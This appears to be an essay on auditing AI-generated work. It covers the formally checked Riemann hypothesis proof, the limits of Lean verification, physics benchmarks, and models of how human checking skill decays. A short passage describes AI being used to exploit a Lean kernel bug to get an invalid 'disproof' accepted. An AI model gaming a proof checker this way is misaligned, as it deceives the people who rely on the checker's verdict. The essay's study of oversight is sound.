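| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
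| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked on an exported file that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors.

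Andrew Sutherland of MIT did similar checks and published the files and commands needed to repeat them. His fastest full check took just over three minutes on a large computer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists runs that failed at first. Two older checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Another hit its time limit on five files, which passed once he raised the limit. Recognising that these failures didn't point to an error in the proof took some knowledge of the software.

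On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proved the same five statements, and six checkers accepted it. Even this version would take a long time to read, but nobody has to read it to know that the result is correct.

### What people still had to judge

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on two lines of code. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s:

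if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they built the formal zeta function. Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis left out the condition "s ≠ 1", and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the gap. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so it assigns one there too. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis was true. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives the value as about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

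To notice the gap, a reviewer had to know how the zeta function behaves at 1 and how Lean treats undefined values. Similarly, a reviewer had to know COBOL's conventions and what the bank intended to notice the rounding error.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Mathlib had no statement for these, so people had to read the ones in his release. One covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that changing "0 <" to "0 ≤" would make this statement false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

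These statements are short because Mathlib already contains most of the definitions they need, but Xena gives examples where it doesn't. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the AI proved the theorem from them. That is only partly reassuring, since a mistaken definition can also make a theorem easier to prove, as the prime-number example shows.

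The code may not state the result a reader cares about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with a checked proof could easily have assumed that it did.

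People also have to check that nobody has added an extra assumption. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Rubinstein and Sutherland both found only the three standard ones. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, which rules out a secretly altered definition of the zeta function. Amateurs could learn these checks fairly quickly.

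### Whether to trust the checkers

The kernel itself can contain bugs. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, someone used AI in July 2026 to produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof relied on a kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a formal report.

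Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers for many years, then a burst of them in 2026 as AI became good at looking for them. He has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends its strictest checks for them.

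The main defence against a faulty checker is to use several written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Joachim Breitner also supervised the creation of con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. De Moura notes that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language.

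Claude wrote con-leche and the proof that it is sound, under Breitner's supervision. Rubinstein and Sutherland also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks of a proof that Claude had helped to find. This apparently serious lack of independence matters less here than in Go, where researchers scored players with the kind of program the players had learned from. Other people wrote several of the Lean checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. Lean's official kernel also accepted con-leche's soundness proof.

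Experts could still approve a bad proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a public bet on whether this will happen within a year. A proof counts only if an AI generated it, at least two experienced Lean programmers examined it, and the flaw took at least 48 hours to discover. The Lean community could learn more by planting subtle errors in definitions and seeing how many its reviewers catch.

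### Who maintains Mathlib

Mathlib is an open-source project whose contributors are volunteers, according to the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Many of its reviewers are academics who also teach and do research, and proposed additions can wait a long time for review. Paid staff support some of the work. According to Lean's timeline, the AI company Harmonic has donated to the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops the language, so the community gets some of its money from a company whose products it may have to check.

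The community has several ways to bring in new people. The Xena Project, aimed particularly at undergraduates, turns mathematics questions into levels of a computer game. Lean immediately shows students whether each step works. This comes close to deliberate practice at writing proofs, but it doesn't teach students to notice wrong definitions, because Lean accepts them. Students need human reviewers for that, and in 2026 the community ran a bootcamp to train more reviewers.

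AI is making Lean easier to use, but it is also making it harder for reviewers to keep up. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify their own papers. This could bring many experts into the community, but they might never learn enough Lean to judge whether the AI has stated their theorems correctly.

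AI-written mathematics is already outgrowing Mathlib. Tau Ceti, a library in which AI writes and reviews the code while people set the direction, has more than 3 million lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see great promise in formalising mathematics on a large scale, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage". If later work builds on definitions that nobody has read, people will have to check more and more before trusting a new theorem.

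Volunteers also need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to one with 500 gigabytes. Relying on the audited company for equipment makes an auditor less independent.

### Research without a formal proof

Most research has no Lean proof, so experts have to check it themselves, and they can be wrong about which answer is correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the answers, which the researchers converted into numbers where necessary so that a computer could compare them.

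OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. The researchers initially thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers matched those solutions once the experts had corrected them.

The experts knew these subjects as well as anyone and had worked the problems out themselves, yet they missed their own errors until Astra's disagreement prompted them to look again. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have been marked correct. A community that tests its auditors with seeded errors should therefore recheck the answer key whenever a good auditor disagrees with it.

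An amateur would have struggled to settle those disagreements. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, because specialists in one area often don't know the terminology of another. The errors are also becoming harder to find. Some weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have spotted easily, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler mistakes. In one case it used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the different data given in the question.

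*PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI in theoretical physics, points out that even a correct number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. A calculation can reach the right answer through a step that fails in other cases. To check a new argument properly, a reader has to work out what each step requires and whether anything is missing, which is most of what its author had to do.

Osano describes the worry that students will delegate mathematics before they can do it themselves. He notes that students often learn to recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it to decide whether a particular function has one. This gap matters more with Lean, because Lean checks the steps of a proof but leaves people to judge the definitions, and someone who can only recite a definition is unlikely to notice a missing clause.

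There is some evidence that checkers need to understand less of a proof when it is formal. Before the recent AI results, Johan Commelin led a team that verified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who still had "some small lingering doubts" about it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof, using Lean as a guide. But they were skilled enough to write the formal proof themselves, so this is weak evidence about what amateurs could do.

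People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof, with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A volunteer atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps the argument's 14 main components and links them to the code. Mathematicians will need to understand proofs like this one to write and check the definitions for later work, though people who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true need neither the guide nor the atlas.

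Physicists may find it harder to acquire that understanding. Chandra and colleagues say some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, who could learn the techniques and get an original result. They now consider these problems suitable only as exercises. A practice community could keep setting them, but students would no longer get the satisfaction or the publication that came with solving them first.

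### Software, medicine and policy

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, in which a machine checks the reasoning and a person checks only that the formal statement captures what people want. It warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is "worse than no proof at all". The approach should work best where the goal can be stated briefly and people agree on it.

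De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how AI converted zlib, a data compression program, into Lean and then proved that compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte and decompressing it returns the original. Anyone can understand that goal, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also meet it, so the theorem doesn't show that the files get any smaller. The new version also passed zlib's existing tests, which cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

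For larger systems, people often prove properties of a simplified model. According to Lean, Amazon's cloud division has proved security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for controlling who may access what, and tests whether the real code behaves the same way. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean. Its author concluded that such an application could only "partly" be made correct by construction, and most of the work was ordinary engineering.

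For example, a programmer could try to prove that the shop's payment code never charges a customer twice for the same order, but the proof would need a model of how the bank behaves. If the programmer assumed that the bank's replies always arrive, Lean could accept the proof and the shop would still charge some customers twice. The reviewer would no longer need to read the code, but would still have to know that replies can get lost. A community that kept up only its knowledge of Lean would miss the error.

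In medicine, engineers could prove that an infusion pump never exceeds the dose a doctor has set. No formal definition settles whether that dose is right for the patient or whether a shadow on a mammogram is harmless, so neither can be proved. In policy, people also disagree about the goal. A government could prove that its benefit rules never leave claimants worse off for earning more, but people who accept the proof could still object that the rules give too little to those who cannot work.

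## How much practice and how many checkers an audit would need

Most professional work has no formal specification, so organisations will still need people to judge it. Two economic models from 2026 suggest that a few hours of practice a week preserve much less skill than a full-time job, and that having more amateurs can make up for this only if they make different mistakes from one another. The models use invented numbers, so they show how practice and staffing affect an audit but can't predict how well a real group would do.

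### Replacing a job with practice

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe how skill at judging work grows and fades. With simplified symbols, their equation is:

dS/dt = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − r × S

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Skill, built up through experience |
| E | Time spent studying theory |
| W | Time spent doing the work |
| P | Time spent practising, where the aim is to learn and not to produce anything |
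| σ | Fidelity, from 0 to 1: how much an hour of practice teaches compared with an hour of work |
| γ | The weight of theory, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | How quickly study and experience turn into skill |
| r | The rate at which skill fades |

The equation multiplies study by experience, so a community that only read about its subject would eventually lose all its skill. Catalini and colleagues think theory matters most in fields like theoretical physics and least in fields like entrepreneurship.

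Skill settles at the level where learning balances forgetting. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and γ is 0.3, so experience counts for more than theory. AI takes over the job. The programmer studies as much as before but replaces the work with five hours of weekly practice at a fidelity of 0.8, which teach as much as four hours of work. In the long run, the programmer keeps (4 ÷ 40)^0.7, or about 20%, of the original skill. Other assumptions give different results:

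| Weekly practice | Fidelity | Weight of theory | Long-run skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 5 hours | 1 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 10 hours | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |
| 20 hours | 0.8 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 5 hours | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |

Once practice is fairly realistic, extra hours help much more than extra realism. A community with little money should therefore spend it on members' time before buying a better simulator.

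The equation may underestimate the value of practice, because it caps fidelity at 1, which means an hour of practice can never teach more than an hour of work. But Catalini and colleagues also expect AI-generated simulations to teach far more efficiently than ordinary work does, and the lumbar-puncture course showed that three hours of focused training can beat years of haphazard experience. If each hour of practice taught as much as three hours of work, five hours a week would preserve about half of the programmer's skill.

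A community might be slow to notice its decline, because a club of former professionals could look healthy for a decade without training anyone to replace them. By the equation, if skill fades at a rate of 10% a year, the programmer in the first row still has about half of the original skill after ten years. A newcomer starting with no skill and keeping the same schedule would reach only about 13% of the programmer's original level in that time.

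Nobody has measured how much practice auditors need or how many checkers an audit needs. An auditor who keeps 20% of a skill won't necessarily find 20% of the errors, so organisations need to measure error detection separately.

### How a better checker can leave people weaker

Gan and Gan measure detection with *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard index that takes account of both missed errors and false alarms:

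d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of sound work flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who finds half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who flags work at random has a d′ of 0.

If sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, general knowledge contributes 0.25, the reviewers' expertise 2.46 and an automated checker 6.25. The total is 8.96, which gives a d′ of 2.99. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewers find 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50% without it.

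Gan and Gan then ask how much expertise an organisation would choose to maintain. Their imaginary organisation pays for training, for keeping some routine work by hand as practice, and for all the harm from missed errors. It keeps total costs as low as possible. They compare three checkers, each of which eventually fails after working for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Ten periods later |
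|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker leaves so few errors that extra human skill hardly reduces them, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff find only 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no specialist training would find. Bainbridge warned that automation erodes the skills of the people who back it up, and in this model that can happen even when managers foresee the loss and bear its full cost.

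The managers' choice is also reasonable on average. Over many periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. When the checker fails, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on what can go wrong during a failure. The long-run averages assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down, but a major software change could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time.

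These results come from a model in which reviewers lose 15% of their expertise per period without practice or training, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. They also depend on the checker replacing human expertise. Some tools instead make expertise more useful, for example by pointing an expert to evidence that a beginner couldn't interpret. An organisation with such a tool might have good reason to train its people more.

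### Why an organisation can't wait to retrain

Managers may hope to rebuild their staff's skills after the checker fails, but training takes time. Gan and Gan give a simple example in which an organisation needs 1 unit of capability, loses 10% each period, and has to wait four periods before new training has any effect. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To still have 1 unit at the last of these decisions, it has to start with:

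1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

So it needs about 37% more capability than the minimum. It would need about 2.6 times the minimum if training took ten periods to have an effect. The requirement would be lower if some trainees were already due to qualify, or if reviewers regained skill by checking work during the failure.

The example is only arithmetic, so the periods could be weeks or years. But the delay matters a great deal for communities that mostly train beginners. A company that starts looking for apprentices after its checker fails will have to make its most urgent decisions without them.

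### How many amateurs can replace an expert

Catalini and colleagues calculate a person's capacity to check work by multiplying skill by time. By that measure, five people who each have 20% of an expert's skill can do as much checking as one expert in the same time. Gan and Gan's detection model is a better starting point. It covers only independent sources of evidence, but adding a correlation to the formula extends it to people who make some of the same mistakes.

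As an illustration, take amateurs who each have a d′ of 1. At 5% false alarms, one of them finds 26% of errors. Suppose several judge the same work separately, each rating how suspicious it is, and the organisation averages their ratings. If n people are equally skilled and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the group's d′ is:

d′ × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. The table gives the share of errors the group would find, still at 5% false alarms:

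| Number of amateurs | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 39% |
| 9 | 91% | 72% | 49% |
| 25 | Over 99% | 86% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 94% | 57% |

Nine amateurs would make an excellent audit team if their judgments were independent. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.3, they find only about half the errors, and adding more people can't raise that above about 57%. A single expert with a d′ of 2 would find 64%. Recruiting more people therefore helps little if they all learned from the same AI tutor or can see its verdict before they answer. It would be easier to hide the verdict and other members' answers until everyone has responded.

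How the group combines its judgements also affects how many errors it catches. Suppose nine independent amateurs give only a yes or no, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound work. If the organisation acts only when at least five of them object, it will catch about 6% of errors. If it acts when at least two object, it will catch about 72% and wrongly flag about 7% of sound work. Asking the amateurs to rate their suspicion on a scale like the one mammogram readers use, then averaging the ratings, works better than either rule because it keeps information about how suspicious each person was.

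Even independent amateurs would need many hours to check an AI's work. A company's AI might produce 1,000 software changes a week, ten of them faulty, and each change might take an hour to review. Reviewing every change nine times would take 9,000 hours, or 1,800 volunteers giving five hours a week. They would catch about nine of the ten faults. A team of 25 full-time experts with a d′ of 2 could review every change once and catch about six. Volunteers already struggle to keep up with AI output on sites they care about, so finding 1,800 to review one company's software seems unrealistic.

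The volunteers would also flag about 50 sound changes, so an expert would have to examine nearly 60 changes to find the nine faulty ones. That is far fewer than 1,000, so amateurs could save experts a great deal of time, but the experts would still be needed.

The people who settle disagreements can become the bottleneck. Gan and Gan found an example in the records of ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the list of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule on reciprocal reviewing. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews, rose by only 31.9%. Submissions per listed area chair therefore rose from 11.6 to 14.1, though actual workloads may have differed.

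A company would need much less checking if people reviewed only a random sample of changes. If reviewers who caught every error found none in 300 changes, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its changes were faulty. With the nine independent amateurs, the limit would be about 1.1%, and with one amateur it would be about 3.8%. Sampling can show whether the AI is generally reliable, which may be the most realistic job for a small community. But it would miss most individual errors, so it isn't enough where a single mistake could be disastrous.

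### Testing auditors with planted errors

All these calculations depend on knowing people's d′ and how often they make the same mistakes as each other. An organisation can measure both by seeding the material they check with known errors. Programmers already plant faults in software to see whether their checks catch them.

For the payment code, an expert could take a sound version and remove the unique reference that lets the bank discard duplicates. Reviewers would see this version mixed with many sound ones and, without AI help, rate how suspicious each was and say where any problem lay. The organisation would calculate each person's d′ from their missed errors and false alarms, then compare which cases different people got wrong.

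A reliable test needs a lot of cases. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. An amateur who scored 1 might therefore have a true d′ anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5, which means finding between 13% and 44% of errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because people flag so few of them. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. A test of this size can identify people far below the required standard, but it would probably miss a small decline in one person. To detect gradual decline, the organisation would have to combine many people's results or compare tests taken further apart in time.

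Testing could also serve as practice. If each case took half an hour, 200 cases would fill about two hours a week for a year. Members could see the answers once everyone had finished, and the organisation would then need new cases for the following year. Thousands of people could use the same set, so a large community would spend much less per member on cases than a small one.

The organisation should also test people with the checker, and test the checker alone. If people using the checker do worse than they should, given their evidence and the checker's, they may be deferring to it, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence. If the checker scores lower on new work, it may have stopped working properly without anyone noticing, which could happen when a new AI model makes a type of mistake the checker has never seen.

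How often to retest depends on how quickly the skill fades. Gawron describes a 1972 study of simulated space flight in which skill at following procedures declined sharply after one month without practice, while skill at controlling the vehicle held up fairly well for about three months. Auditing is probably closer to following procedures, so members tested once a year could fall below standard long before their next test. Because the study's results may not carry over to auditing, a community should set the interval from its own members' results.

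Seeded errors test only whether people can find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A group could be good at finding missing references and sign mistakes and still overlook a new kind of error. Tests should also include unfamiliar work, where checkers are most likely to fail.

Gan and Gan propose testing whether AI checkers cause people to lose skill by giving a checker to different teams in random order and repeatedly measuring the teams' performance without it. A second randomised comparison could give some teams extra training. Randomisation would help distinguish lost skill from changes in workload or patients, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not do.

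### What reactor operators have to do

American nuclear regulations, published online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require licensed reactor operators to practice as well as pass tests. Operators at power reactors must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, which averages between four and five hours a week. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

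Operators also train continuously, in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination as well as the yearly operating test. The standard programme lists 27 tasks and faults. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including a misplaced control rod and a failure in an automatic control system. They can practise on a simulator that closely resembles their plant, and those who perform poorly go through accelerated retraining.

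The rules also require less practice when less is at stake. Operators of research and test reactors need only four hours each quarter, and six supervised hours if they fall short. A community could likewise require more practice from people who audit medical software than from those who check a shop's help pages.

Gan and Gan suggest that auditors adopt three of these ideas: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and a supervised return for anyone who has practised too little. They would set the minimum at the amount of practice people need to meet a detection target. The reactor rule instead sets its minimum in shifts, and airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days.

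The reactor system is harder for amateurs to copy. An operator's licence covers one facility and expires when the operator leaves the company. This ensures that operators know their plant, just as a COBOL auditor has to know the bank they are auditing. But it also excludes retired operators, however well they have kept up their skills. An AI company that wanted outside auditors would have to let them practise on its systems and past failures.

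The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, is revising the rules, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version.

### Who would pay for the practice

If a company gave 100 reviewers five paid hours of practice a week, it would lose the working time of 12.5 full-time employees and would also have to pay experts to write and mark the tests. Companies that compete on cost will be reluctant to do this, particularly while their AI checker works well.

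Organisations have even less reason to pay to keep expertise if other people suffer from their mistakes. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that has the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter of the expertise it would keep if it bore all of it. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff find 23% of errors instead of 50%.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to make companies bear more of these costs, for example by requiring them to insure against harm from their AI. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for evidence that the company's auditors could find errors. But insurers need records of past failures to set premiums, and Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurance may be unable to cover the worst harms.

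Making companies pay for all the harm may not be enough to keep their staff skilled. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker bears the full cost of errors and still lets its staff's skills decline. Keeping enough expertise to find at least half the errors during any failure would raise its total costs by about 15%, so a regulator that wanted this protection would have to require it.

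Public money may also be justified, because one company's work on checking can produce tools and knowledge that its competitors use for free. Catalini and colleagues propose that governments fund "flight simulators for work", subsidise independent auditors and maintain public records of AI failures. Those records would be good practice material, though a community would still need private cases for its tests.

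Nuclear regulation offers another funding model. The NRC charges the companies it regulates annual fees, plus fees for licensing and inspections. An AI regulator could charge companies in proportion to how much high-risk work they give to AI, and use the money to pay for practice and tests. Because the companies would pay without choosing their auditors, the auditors would have less reason to go easy on them.

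### Waiting, or using another checker

An organisation needs fewer skilled people if its decisions can wait. If the usual checker fails, the shop could keep its old payment code until the checker works again or an outside expert is available. In Gan and Gan's main example, waiting also gives staff time to retrain, and detection at the organisation with the best checker rises from 21.5% to 62.6% after five periods. But the example assumes training takes effect in the next period, so the wait would be longer if training took longer to work. Waiting doesn't help a doctor with an emergency patient or a company that has to fix a security flaw before attackers use it.

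Reviewers can also be more cautious while the checker is down. If the same organisation accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, its staff find 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure, up from 21.5%. A company with 990 sound changes a week would then set aside about 200 of them instead of 50. This may be worthwhile for a few days, but people who face that many false alarms for months may start to ignore them.

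A second automated checker could be cheaper than either option if the two don't fail together. Suppose each checker has a d′ of 2 and alone finds 64% of errors at 5% false alarms. Together they find 88% if their mistakes are independent, but only 68% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.8. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to check AI can create false confidence. Two checkers from the same supplier could also go offline at the same time.

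Checkers bought from different suppliers may still share blind spots. The same trap worked against rival Go programs, for example. To find out, an organisation would have to test both checkers on errors that neither has seen. It would need people who understand the work well enough to plant those errors, so even an organisation that relied entirely on automated checkers would have to keep a few experts in practice.
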